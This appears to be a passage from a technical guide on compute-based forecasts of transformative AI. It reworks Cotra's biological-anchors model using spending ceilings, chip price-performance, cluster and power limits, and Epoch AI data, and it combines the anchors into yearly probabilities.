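| 2030 | $4 billion | $5.7 billion | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 6 × 10²⁷ to 9 × 10²⁷ |
| 2040 | $64 billion | $181 billion | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | 1.6 × 10³⁰ to 4.6 × 10³⁰ |
| 2050 | $550 billion (ceiling) | $550 billion (ceiling) | 4.1 × 10²⁰ | 2.3 × 10³² |

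The faster path reaches the ceiling around 2043 and the slower one around 2047. They are furthest apart in the early 2040s, by about half an OOM, which moves the crossing by less than a year and a half at Cotra's other rates. After 2047 the choice makes no difference. (Her own curve bends more gently, because she expected the doubling time to lengthen as spending neared the ceiling.)

### Why $1 billion, and why $100 billion

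When Cotra wrote, the largest published run was AlphaStar's, at roughly $1 million. For a run to reach $1 billion by 2025, spending would have to double every six months. She thought this was in line with the recent pace and that companies like Google could afford it. She expected several companies to spend a few hundred million dollars on a run that produced only promising research. In 2022, after technology stocks had fallen sharply, she thought a billion-dollar run by 2025 was somewhat less likely.

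For 2040, she asked how much a company could raise if it believed it could train a transformative model. Microsoft and Alphabet each had more than $100 billion in cash, and large technology companies were worth about ten times their cash. She guessed that such a company could borrow 10% to 50% of its market value for one risky venture, or $100 billion to $500 billion, and that AI companies would grow as a share of the economy. A project costing hundreds of billions of dollars was therefore possible. But a whole project, including salaries, data and smaller experiments, costs 2 to 10 times as much as the compute for the final run, so she settled on $100 billion for that run.

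### The ceiling of 1% of GDP

Cotra assumed that spending on compute for a single training run could reach about 1% of a year's GDP, a ceiling based on two American government projects. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about 1.7% of one year's GDP spread over five years, an average of 0.34% a year. The Apollo programme of Moon landings cost about 3.6% of a year's GDP over its four peak years, an average of 0.9% a year.

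Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* uses each project's peak year instead. Annual spending peaked at 0.4% of GDP for the Manhattan Project and 0.8% for NASA during Apollo, equivalent to about $122 billion and $244 billion today. (NASA's peak is below Cotra's four-year average for Apollo alone, so the two calculations must define spending or GDP differently.) Epoch AI estimates that a national project on this scale could carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027. On Cotra's curve, the largest run doesn't reach that size until about 2036.

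One objection is that the comparison is between the cost of whole projects and the cost of a single training run, which is only part of a project. If the final run takes between a tenth and a half of a project's budget, as Cotra supposed, then a run costing 1% of GDP implies a project costing 2% to 10%. Apollo's 3.6% is near the bottom of that range. Applying the same fractions to Apollo, one of her own precedents, the ceiling for a run should perhaps be nearer 0.4% to 1.8% of GDP, or lower if Manhattan is the better guide.

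How much a project can spend also depends on who funds it. Governments funded both projects and did not need to earn the money back. A company would need to, and it would have to control a much larger share of the economy than any AI developer does now before it could put 1% of GDP into one training run. But investors may put more into something they expect to be enormously profitable than voters would put into a Moon landing.

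The economy as a whole can evidently support spending on this scale. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies expect to invest nearly $700 billion in AI-related capital in 2026, about 2.3% of US GDP. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the total at close to $1 trillion a year, already more than three times the proposed ceiling. But these sums cover many companies, and some of the money goes to leases and power contracts for later years. They weaken the claim that a country wouldn't spend 1% of GDP on AI, but they don't show that anyone would spend that much on one training run.

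The forecast is not very sensitive to the exact percentage. Raising the ceiling from 1% to 2% of GDP would add 0.3 OOM to available compute once spending reached the new ceiling. With Cotra's rates for hardware prices, GDP growth and the medium-horizon anchor's algorithmic progress, a crossing after that point would come about a year earlier.

### What a dollar of chips buys

Cotra's 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar is her 2020 figure of 10¹⁷, doubled twice. She chose the 2.5-year halving time as a compromise between the slow fall in prices from 2008 to 2018 and the faster earlier trend, which had lasted much longer and continued through several changes of technology. She also expected a one-off gain of about sixfold within five to ten years, as designers specialised chips for AI. Keeping data closer to the circuits that use it would cut costs by a factor of three, and using 8-bit instead of 16-bit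 numbers would halve them again.

Her model stops the improvement at 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar, which the trend reaches in about 2078. By then prices would have fallen by more than six OOM, and she thought only exotic hardware such as optical computers could push them far below what silicon allows. She called these estimates the "most likely to be knowably mistaken" of all she made, because she had not consulted any hardware experts, and she trusted them only to about 2040.

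By 2022 she had raised the 2025 figure nearly tenfold, to 3.8 × 10¹⁸. She had based the old figure on renting a V100, a chip from 2018, and the newer A100 gave two to three times as much computation per dollar. Large companies also paid two to three times less than the public rental price, and developers were using about half of their chips' maximum speed instead of a third. Taking the three corrections as 2.5, 2.5 and 1.5 gives a product of 9.4, which accounts for the whole revision. The corrections change the level but don't change the halving time, so at her rates they bring the crossing forward by a fixed two or three years.

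The measured price of compute has since fallen faster than Cotra projected. Epoch AI divided the combined performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by the money buyers spent on them. After inflation, performance per dollar grew by a factor of 1.49 a year (90% interval 1.36 to 1.66). That is 0.17 OOM a year, compared with Cotra's 0.12. The estimate replaces an earlier one of 1.37, which is just inside the interval.

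Twelve quarters is a short record, and the improvement was uneven. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's new Blackwell chips. Somewhat reassuringly, a longer comparison gives the same average of 1.49-fold a year. Nvidia's GB300, on sale since 2025, costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and performs about 200 times as well, a 37-fold gain per dollar over nine years.

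Epoch AI's measure multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long scores the same. A forecaster who counts FLOP without regard to precision has to add that gain separately. If developers switch from 16-bit to 8-bit training, each dollar buys up to twice as many FLOP, as Cotra foresaw, but this is a one-time gain of at most 0.3 orders of magnitude.

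### How fast the largest runs have grown

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that training compute for the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or 0.7 OOM, while training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. Dividing compute growth by cost growth implies that the compute a dollar buys grew 1.43-fold a year, close to the measured trend in chips. On these figures, spending accounts for nearly four fifths of the OOM growth in compute. Epoch AI also attributes most of the longer trend, 4.4-fold a year since 2010, to spending.

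Cotra's rates from 2025 onwards are far lower. She assumes that spending and price-performance each double every 2.5 years, so available compute grows by 0.24 OOM (a factor of 1.7) a year. If algorithms improve by 0.45 OOM a year, an 8 OOM gap takes 11.6 years to close at her rate and 7 years at Epoch AI's. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* calls Cotra "pretty close" on both spending and price-performance. That description is much more accurate for the years up to 2025, when she assumed that spending would quadruple annually, than for the years after.

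Cotra's curve starts at 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, close to the size of the largest known training run. That run produced Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, and used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Epoch AI. The most expensive known run cost roughly $400 million, counting only hardware wear and energy. If that run was Grok 4's, the budget was less than half of Cotra's $1 billion, but a dollar bought about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, three times what she expected in 2020, so the two errors roughly cancelled. Her 2022 estimate of price-performance, combined with her original budget, would have given 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, nearly eight times what Grok 4 used.

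It is less clear whether training compute has kept growing fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest run by September 2026 would have been about seven times the size of Grok 4's, but Grok 4's was still the largest known. Cost growth may have slowed too. A chart by the writer Poleg, based on Epoch AI's database, shows the cost of the most expensive run rising about tenfold between GPT-4 in March 2023 and July 2026. That is only a doubling each year, whereas 3.5-fold annual growth would have multiplied the cost by about 60. Larger runs may well have taken place in secret, since developers now disclose little and the database covers only some runs. Even so, forecasters have reason to be wary of assuming that costs have grown 3.5-fold a year since GPT-4.

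Company accounts give firmer evidence of growth, but they cover a company's total compute spending rather than one project's. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's compute spending at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, an annual rate of nearly $40 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

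At those growth rates, each company's total compute spending would pass 1% of US GDP (currently about $305 billion) in 2028. That total includes serving customers and running experiments as well as training. Epoch AI's breakdown of Anthropic's costs separates research from other computing. A forecaster who treated the total as spending on one training run would overstate the compute available for that run many times over.

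### Three prices for the same run

Published costs also differ because people price the hardware in different ways. The amortised cost is the chips'價格 multiplied by the fraction of their working life that the run uses, usually plus electricity. The rental cost is the number of chip-hours multiplied by the hourly price per chip, which includes the owner's profit. The purchase price is what the developer pays for the entire cluster before the run can begin.

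Suppose a developer trains a model for 100 days on 100,000 H100s, at 40% of their maximum speed. This takes about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, somewhat less than Grok 4. One guide to the cluster's price is the data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI estimates that it cost $35 billion and has the computing power of 700,000 H100s, which works out to $50,000 per H100 equivalent. The example also uses round numbers for illustration: a four-year working life, electricity at $70 a megawatt-hour, and rent of $2 an hour per H100.

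| Way of counting | What the cost includes | Cost of the run | FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amortised | 100 days out of four years, plus electricity | $370 million | 9 × 10¹⁷ |
| Rental | 240 million chip-hours at $2 | $480 million | 7 × 10¹⁷ |
| Purchase | The whole cluster | $5 billion | 7 × 10¹⁶ |

The same run costs 13.5 times as much by the last method as by the first. Multiplying the price of a $5 billion cluster by an amortised FLOP per dollar overstates the compute of a 100-day run by more than a factor of ten.

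In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues estimated costs for up to 45 models, counting hardware and energy, cloud rental, and research staff. The amortised cost of hardware and energy for the leading models' final training runs grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016 (95% interval 2.0 to 3.1). GPT-4's final run was the most expensive on the same measure, at about $40 million. Staff costs are part of a company's budget, but the available-compute curve should exclude them because they don't buy any FLOP.

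Even the purchase price depends on who is buying. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and pays manufacturing partners to make them, while most other developers buy from Nvidia, whose profit margin is much larger than those partners' margins. In Epoch AI's chip data, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e in late 2025 bought 2.5 times as much performance as a dollar spent on Nvidia's GB300. A government that could make Nvidia sell near cost would get more compute for 1% of GDP than Cotra's curve projects.

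### When spending reaches the ceiling

The gap between the cost of the largest run of 2025 and the ceiling depends on the accounting method. The next table gives the year in which each of the three mid-2025 costs above would reach 1% of US GDP, assuming that this 1% was $300 billion in 2025 and grows by 3% a year.

| Growth in the cost of the largest run | Amortised | Rental | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
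| 3.5-fold a year (Epoch AI) | 2030 | 2030 | 2028 |
| 2.4-fold a year (Cottier and colleagues) | 2033 | 2033 | 2030 |
| 2-fold a year (known runs since GPT-4) | 2035 | 2035 | 2031 |
| 1.3-fold a year (Cotra, from 2025) | 2052 | 2051 | 2042 |

Counting the purchase price brings the date forward by two years when costs grow quickly and by ten years when they grow at Cotra's rate. The table assumes that all three costs grow equally fast, which holds only if runs stay the same length. A longer run raises the amortised and rental costs but not the cluster's purchase price.

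Epoch AI's older study of dollar costs reached a similar date from a much lower starting cost. It began with $3.27 million for Minerva, a 2022 Google model, and applied growth of 0.49 orders of magnitude a year, which takes the cost past $233 billion in 2032. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 2031 to 2036, which reflects only uncertainty about the growth rate and not the chance that the trend breaks. The study's own best guess did not simply extrapolate the trend.

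The date alone can mislead, because the same spending limit allows a different amount of compute under each of the three methods. If 1% of GDP is the amortised cost of a 100-day run, the cluster costs about $4 trillion, or more than 13% of US GDP. If 1% of GDP is the purchase price, the cluster costs $300 billion. If 1% of GDP is the rental bill, $300 billion at $2 an hour pays for about 62 million H100s for 100 days, but somebody would first have had to spend about $3 trillion on them.

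Cotra's inputs mix these methods. She based the budget on cash and borrowing, which is money available up front, but converted it into FLOP at a rental price. This is harmless while one project rents a small part of a large stock of chips, but doubtful near the spending ceiling, where the project would need more hardware than all the world's AI companies buy in a year. Amortised cost is the right measure if other users will pay for the cluster during the rest of its life; otherwise the purchase price is safer. For a run near 1% of GDP, the purchase price seems the better guide to what anyone could finance, though part of the cluster would surely have other uses.

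Whether the spending ceiling is set on amortised cost or purchase price affects when available compute reaches the requirement. Suppose the gap between them is 8 orders of magnitude (OOM) in mid-2025, algorithms improve by 0.45 OOM a year, and available compute grows by 0.7 OOM a year. With no ceiling, the gap closes in 7 years. Once spending reaches a ceiling, compute can grow only through cheaper chips and a larger economy, which together add 0.19 OOM a year. The gap closes 8.2 years after mid-2025 with an amortised ceiling and 9.9 years after with a purchase-price ceiling.

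## Checking the budget against time, chips, power and competing uses

Money only becomes a training run if somebody has enough chips, can power them and is willing to keep them on one job for months. A forecaster can check a spending projection by estimating the compute of the same run without using prices:

**training FLOP = number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds of training**

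Utilisation is the fraction of its maximum speed that a chip achieves during training. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) assumes 40%. Available compute is the lower of the limits set by money and hardware.

### One large cluster, worked through

In November 2026 the largest known AI data centre was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis. Epoch AI estimates that it has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. If one run used the whole site for 100 days, or 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds, it would perform

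1.5 × 10⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ **5 × 10²⁷ FLOP**

Cotra's curve gives a budget of $1.3 billion for 2026, which buys about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP at her prices. Running that much computation takes only about 200,000 H100s for 100 days, so her projection easily passes the check on chips. The budget would run out long before the chips did, since renting the equivalent of all of Colossus 2 for 100 days at $2 per H100-hour would cost $7.2 billion.

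The faster projection, in which training compute grows fivefold a year, is less clearly feasible. Starting from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025, it reaches about 4 × 10²⁷ by November 2026, which would occupy most of Colossus 2 for 100 days, and 1.6 × 10³⁰ by July 2030. The 2030 run would need the equivalent of 450 million H100s for 100 days, more than twenty times all the AI computing capacity sold by the end of 2025. A forecaster who looked only at the budget would miss this, because $400 million growing 3.5-fold a year comes to about $210 billion by then, less than 1% of US GDP.

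The result for Colossus 2 could be too high or too low by a factor of two. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* defines an H100 equivalent by peak speed on 8-bit numbers, but 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is the H100's speed on 16-bit numbers. A developer that trained entirely in 8-bit could therefore get up to twice as much compute. It could also get less, because utilisation may be lower than 40%. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15% to 35% for two Chinese companies, whose H800 chips match the H100's peak speed but have slower memory and connections.

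Pilz and colleagues also used the formula in reverse, dividing the compute of past runs by their length and by 40% to get the cluster speed each run required. From 2019 to early 2025, the largest company-owned clusters were consistently about ten times as fast as the largest runs required. That margin may have shrunk since. If Grok 4's run took 100 days, it needed about 145,000 H100s, and xAI's original Colossus had 200,000 chips in March 2025.

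### How long a run is worth continuing

Developers have increased training compute partly by training for longer. Epoch AI estimates from 38 leading language models released since 2020 that run length has grown 1.4-fold a year (90% interval: 1.3 to 1.5). Pilz and colleagues calculate that the largest runs would last 16 months by 2030 if this continued. Epoch AI expects growth to stop well before then, because a developer that starts a long run early is stuck with older chips and algorithms.

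Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* imagines a researcher who has to finish by a fixed date and chooses when to begin. Suppose that better hardware and algorithms together raise efficiency at a continuous rate *r*, and that the developer can't upgrade either one mid-run. Starting L years before the deadline gives L years of training, but with technology that is L years out of date when the run ends. The useful compute is proportional to

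L × e^(−rL)

which is greatest when L = 1/r. Epoch AI's current figures are a threefold annual gain from algorithms and 1.35-fold from hardware, so *r* is ln(3 × 1.35), or 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. A longer run would produce a worse model than one begun later. On the current trend, runs reach this length around May 2027, though the 90% interval extends from August 2025 to September 2029.

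The limit on the length of a training run depends mostly on how fast algorithms improve. At the tenfold annual gain that Anson Ho considers most likely, with Epoch AI's newer hardware rate of 1.49, the best length is only 4.4 months. Developers may have reached that already, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 for between 90 and 165 days. But a team that can add new methods during a run has less reason to stop. Epoch AI leaves hardware budgets out of its main estimate for a similar reason, since developers can add newly bought chips partway through. Nine months is therefore a reasonable planning figure but not a hard limit.

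Lengthening a training run from 100 days to 8.6 months multiplies its compute by 2.6, but a developer can do this only once. Training compute grows fivefold a year, or 0.7 orders of magnitude (OOM). If runs stopped getting longer, it would grow about 3.6-fold, or 0.55 OOM. Suppose that in mid-2025 the compute needed is 8 OOM more than a project can obtain, and that algorithms improve by 0.45 OOM a year. If run length stops growing in mid-2027, closing the gap takes 7.7 years instead of 7. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips, if they could get them.

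### Chips, and who gets to use them

The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Training compute for the leading language models has grown fivefold a year. If both trends continued and training runs stopped getting longer, the largest run's share of new chips would double each year.

Chip manufacturers can't expand output at will. The bottlenecks in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Still, the total computing power of the Google TPUs shipped by Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. Demand has grown too, and Axios reported in April 2026 that the AI industry wasn't buying enough compute to serve its customers,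 despite record investment.

Scarcity also affects the spending projection. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the rental price of a chip-hour had risen by about 30% that year. A developer with a fixed budget would therefore get about 23% fewer chip-hours, even though chips were improving. Projections based on a steady fall in prices depend on supply keeping up with demand.

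So far the leading AI companies have been able to grow faster than chip production because they started with a small share of the chips. In September 2026, Epoch AI published these estimates of the compute each one was using at the end of 2025, for research, training and customers combined:

| Developer | H100 equivalents (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
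| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The medians for the five companies add up to the equivalent of 6.1 million H100s. Chip sellers had delivered the equivalent of about 20 million by then, but installation takes months, so perhaps 12 to 16 million were running. The five companies therefore had roughly two fifths to half of the working total. The rest ran things such as recommendation systems, image generators and smaller companies' language models.

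A company can increase its compute faster than the industry as a whole only while others hold a share it can take over. In an example from Epoch AI, the top two developers start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their own every year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the total.

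Growth in the total computing power sold may slow as well. Chip performance per dollar rises about 1.49-fold each year, so selling 2.5 times as much computing power each year takes about 1.7 times as much money. Starting from about $1 trillion in 2026, four more years at that pace would bring annual investment in AI to about $8 trillion in 2030, equal to a quarter of current US GDP. Epoch AI concludes that scaling can't continue at this pace for long unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth. It doesn't expect progress to stop, since even constant spending would add to the stock of chips for years.

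This suggests lowering *g* in steps. For the same 8 OOM gap, *g* could be 0.7 until mid-2027, when run length stops growing, then 0.55 until mid-2030, when the leading companies run out of chips to take over, and 0.4 after that. The crossing then comes after 8.2 years, compared with 7 at a constant 0.7. The dates of the steps are guesses, but moving either by a year changes the result by only about two months.

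### Power, and runs spread over several sites

A cluster on one site also needs all its electricity delivered there. Pilz and colleagues found that the power demand of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every year from 2019 to 2025, when Colossus needed about 300 megawatts. They extrapolate to a June 2030 machine with 2 million chips, the 16-bit speed of 20 million H100s, a hardware cost of $200 billion and a power demand of 9 gigawatts. They think the chips and the money are feasible, but that 9 gigawatts, the output of nine nuclear reactors, would be very hard to obtain at one site. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that all the AI chips it had tracked would draw just over 10 gigawatts, before cooling and other overheads.

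Construction has so far gone faster than the extrapolation, which projected that the largest machine would have the equivalent of 500,000 H100s in June 2026 and a million a year later. Colossus 2 had already reached 1.5 million by November 2026. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion data centre, the next known step, to have 3.7 million by January 2028. Since a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, forecasters can identify most of the large sites for the next two years in advance.

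Even Hyperion could barely support fivefold growth. On that trend, the largest run in January 2028 would need 2.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which would occupy the whole site for more than seven months. That is close to the longest run Epoch AI considers worthwhile, and Meta could not use the site for anything else until it finished.

Developers can instead train one model at several sites at once. Pilz and colleagues cite reports that Google DeepMind did this for Gemini 1.0 and OpenAI for GPT-4.5, and they expect power shortages to make it more common. The sites have to keep exchanging updates to the model, so slow connections between them can waste chip time. If developers keep that loss small, a run is limited by the company's total compute rather than the compute at its largest site. OpenAI's data centres used 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 a year earlier, and it forecasts a "low double-digit"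 number of gigawatts in 2027. Its combined sites would then use more power than the single machine that Pilz and colleagues projected for 2030. Power therefore looks like a much tighter limit on single-site training than on a company's total compute, at least until about 2028.

### What a single project can spare

No company puts all its compute into one run. OpenAI spent about $7 billion on cloud computing in 2024, according to Epoch AI's reading of press reports. About $5 billion went to research and development and nearly $2 billion to running models for users. (The split is approximate. It relies partly on projections for the last quarter, and Epoch AI had to guess how OpenAI's accounts spread research costs over several years.)

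Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5's final training run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The geometric means of those ranges are about 63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12, which give a cost of about $400 million, or roughly 6% of OpenAI's $7 billion compute spending for the year. Treating the full $7 billion as the cost of one run would overstate the run's compute about 17-fold, or by 1.2 OOM.

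Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of all OpenAI's released models together took 9.6% of its research compute spending. Most of that spending went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released. Denain and Wu found similar patterns at two much smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai (12.3%) and MiniMax (22.6%), which had disclosed their accounts before going public. Final runs probably make up a somewhat higher share of the FLOP performed than of spending, because they keep chips busier than experiments do.

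Still, the 6% figure understates how large a commitment GPT-4.5 was. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 390,000 at the end of 2024, so it probably had around 200,000 in the middle of the year. The run would have taken up about a third of the company's chips while it lasted. A four-month run can't use the chips' time during the other eight months of the year.

This matters because available compute is the most a project could put into one run, and companies may have chosen to use less than that in the runs that make up the historical trend. The next table applies several definitions to OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025, assuming a 100-day run at 40% utilisation.

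| What goes into the run | H100 equivalents | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 6% of a year's compute, used within 100 days | 380,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |
| A third of the chips, as with GPT-4.5 | 580,000 | 2 × 10²⁷ |
| Half, about the share OpenAI gave to research in 2025 | 870,000 | 3 × 10²⁷ |
| Everything | 1.74 million | 6 × 10²⁷ |

The highest figure is less than five times the lowest. If the gap closes by 0.8 OOM a year, using one instead of the other moves the crossing by about ten months. Half seems a sensible upper limit for a company that still has to serve customers, though it would have to suspend its experiments. A government project with no customers could go higher.

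Actual runs can fall far below any of these figures. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, cites Anthropic's statement that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Renting H100s for a run of that size would cost about $140 million at $2 an hour, while Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter alone. A reply points out that the largest models may still have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Even so, the trend in the size of released models is evidently a poor guide to what a company could train.

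### Where a run begins and ends

Reinforcement learning makes it harder to say what counts as one run. Until 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for everything afterwards, so it hardly mattered whether a forecaster counted the later stages. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives an illustration in which, with the methods behind reasoning models, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could achieve what would otherwise take $200 million and $2 million. OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model, and GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks with less training compute.

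Developers also build several models on one pre-trained base. Epoch AI assumes that training each of OpenAI's early reasoning models added 1% to 30% to the compute used for its base model. Counting only the added training would greatly understate the compute needed, because that training is useless without the base. A larger model may also have written some of the training data, and Epoch AI leaves open whether to count the compute used to train that larger model.

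Cotra's requirement covers everything that turns a random network into a transformative model. A forecaster who uses it should therefore count the training of the base model and all later training, even if the stages took place months apart or on different clusters. The forecaster should also count the training of any larger model that the project first needed to produce the data, but not experiments, which her requirement doesn't include.

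Reinforcement learning also gets fewer FLOP out of each chip, because much of the time goes to generating attempts rather than training on them. Denain and Wu assume 5% to 20% utilisation for this stage in the body of their article, but 1% to 10% in the appendix. If Colossus 2 spent half of its 100 days on pre-training at 40% and half on reinforcement learning at 10%, it would perform about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP instead of 5 × 10²⁷. A forecaster can assume 40% throughout only if the compute requirement also leaves out reinforcement learning.

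### Choosing not to train

A company with the money, chips and power may still decide to wait. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic mainly wanted to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and that no security incident prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

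Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days in the AI Futures Model, though the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which maintains the model, think this is slightly too low. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so most of the progress that feeds into the next model isn't lost. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suggested that the company might have just finished pre-training one set of models and would have spent the time on post-training anyway, which Amodei's announcement neither confirms nor rules out.

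Restricting how a company uses its AI models has a larger effect in the same forecasting model. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. Lifland estimates that waiting this long each time while AI is speeding up its own development would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the AI Futures Project's model themselves and found that a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days. Researchers lose little during the wait because they can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

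A six-week delay at one company doesn't change the crossing formula's result, because the chips are still there. It would delay the actual crossing only if the postponed run were the one that crossed the threshold, and then by at most six weeks unless the delay were extended. A pause of several years at every company able to train such a model would matter more, but the formula has no term for it, so a forecaster who thinks such a pause is likely has to add the delay separately.

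## Combining the estimates into a probability for each year

Entering one value for each input gives one crossing year. Cotra and Epoch AI instead run the calculation over a range of possible values and publish a probability for every year. Working through the calculation once by hand makes it easier to see where those probabilities come from, and Cotra's medium-horizon anchor is a good place to start because she gives it the most weight.

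### Cotra's medium-horizon crossing by hand

With the algorithms of 2020, this anchor requires 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. The requirement halves every two years, so by 2025 it has fallen to about 5 × 10³³. Available compute in 2025 is 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which leaves a gap of

log₁₀(5.3 × 10³³ / 4 × 10²⁶) ≈ 7.1 OOM

If spending doubles every two years, it closes 0.15 OOM of the gap each year. Cheaper computing closes another 0.12, and better algorithms 0.15. At the total rate of 0.42 OOM a year, the 7.1 OOM gap closes in about 17 years, in 2042.

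Cotra's limits delay the crossing a little. She lets algorithms lower this requirement by at most 3 OOM, and they reach that limit in 2040, when the requirement is 3 × 10³¹ FLOP. Available compute is then 4.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP, which is 0.8 OOM short, and it grows by only 0.27 OOM a year, so the crossing moves to 2043, about when spending reaches 1% of GDP. With the slower doubling time of 2.5 years from her best-guess calculation, it moves to 2045.

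The same steps, with the slower doubling time, give a date for each of the other anchors:

| Anchor | Crossing year | Weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2028 | 5% | 5% |
| Short horizon | 2036 | 20% | 25% |
| Genome | 2044 | 10% | 35% |
| Medium horizon | 2045 | 30% | 65% |
| Long horizon | 2062 | 15% | 80% |
| Evolution | 2077 | 10% | 90% |
| None of the six | Not this century | 10% | |

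The running total is already a crude probability distribution. It jumps from 35% to 65% in 2045, which would make 2045 the median.

### From six dates to one curve

Cotra's published median is later because each anchor is a wide distribution, and the table uses only its middle. Her model has a single line for available compute, C(t). For each year, it takes the share of each anchor's distribution that lies below the line, multiplies it by the anchor's weight, and adds up the results:

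**P(t) = Σ wᵢ × Pr(Rᵢ(t) ≤ C(t))**

Here wᵢ is the weight of anchor *i*, and Rᵢ(t) is its requirement with the algorithms of year *t*. In 2045, half of the medium-horizon distribution lies below the line, so that anchor contributes 15 of its possible 30 percentage points. The lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors together add less than their maximum of 35 points because the line has only just passed the middle of the genome anchor. The long-horizon anchor adds very little. The total is therefore probably still under 50%, and it rises more slowly from about 2047, when spending can grow only as fast as the economy.

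The model gives a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and 78% by 2100, according to Convergence Analysis' *Timelines to Transformative AI*. Hadshar adds intermediate figures of about 8% by 2030 and 46% by 2050. Cotra herself rounded the median to 2050. She also reported results for conservative and aggressive inputs, which *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* collects:

| | Conservative | Best guess | Aggressive |
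|---|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2036 | 2% | 18% | 45% |
| Chance by 2100 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Median | 2090 | 2050 | 2040 |

The conservative median is 40 years after the best guess, while the aggressive one is only 10 years before it. Much of this lopsidedness comes from the limits on spending and algorithms. Lowering the medium-horizon requirement by 3 OOM would move the crossing from 2045 to about 2036, but raising it by 3 OOM would move the crossing to about 2066, because most of the extra 3 OOM would have to be gained after spending growth and algorithmic progress had slowed.

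In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra warned that her numbers were "very much in flux" and that many inputs were not well pinned down. But the choice of anchor matters less than one might expect. According to Convergence Analysis, Alexander observed that a forecaster can substantially cut the projected growth in investment and algorithms, put all the weight on one anchor, and still get a median between 2030 and 2070 for four of the six anchors. The exceptions are the long-horizon and evolution anchors.

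*Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* brings up an alternative to Cotra's method of adding up weighted distributions: the Bayesian rule for combining two normal distributions that describe the same quantity. The rule averages their means, giving more weight to the more precise distribution, and the result is narrower than either. Suppose the medium-horizon anchor is centred on 10³⁴·⁵ FLOP and the long-horizon anchor on 10³⁸, each with a standard deviation of 3 OOM (a round number for illustration). With equal weights, both methods give a centre of about 10³⁶ FLOP, but the standard deviation is 3.5 OOM with Cotra's method and 2.1 with the Bayesian rule.

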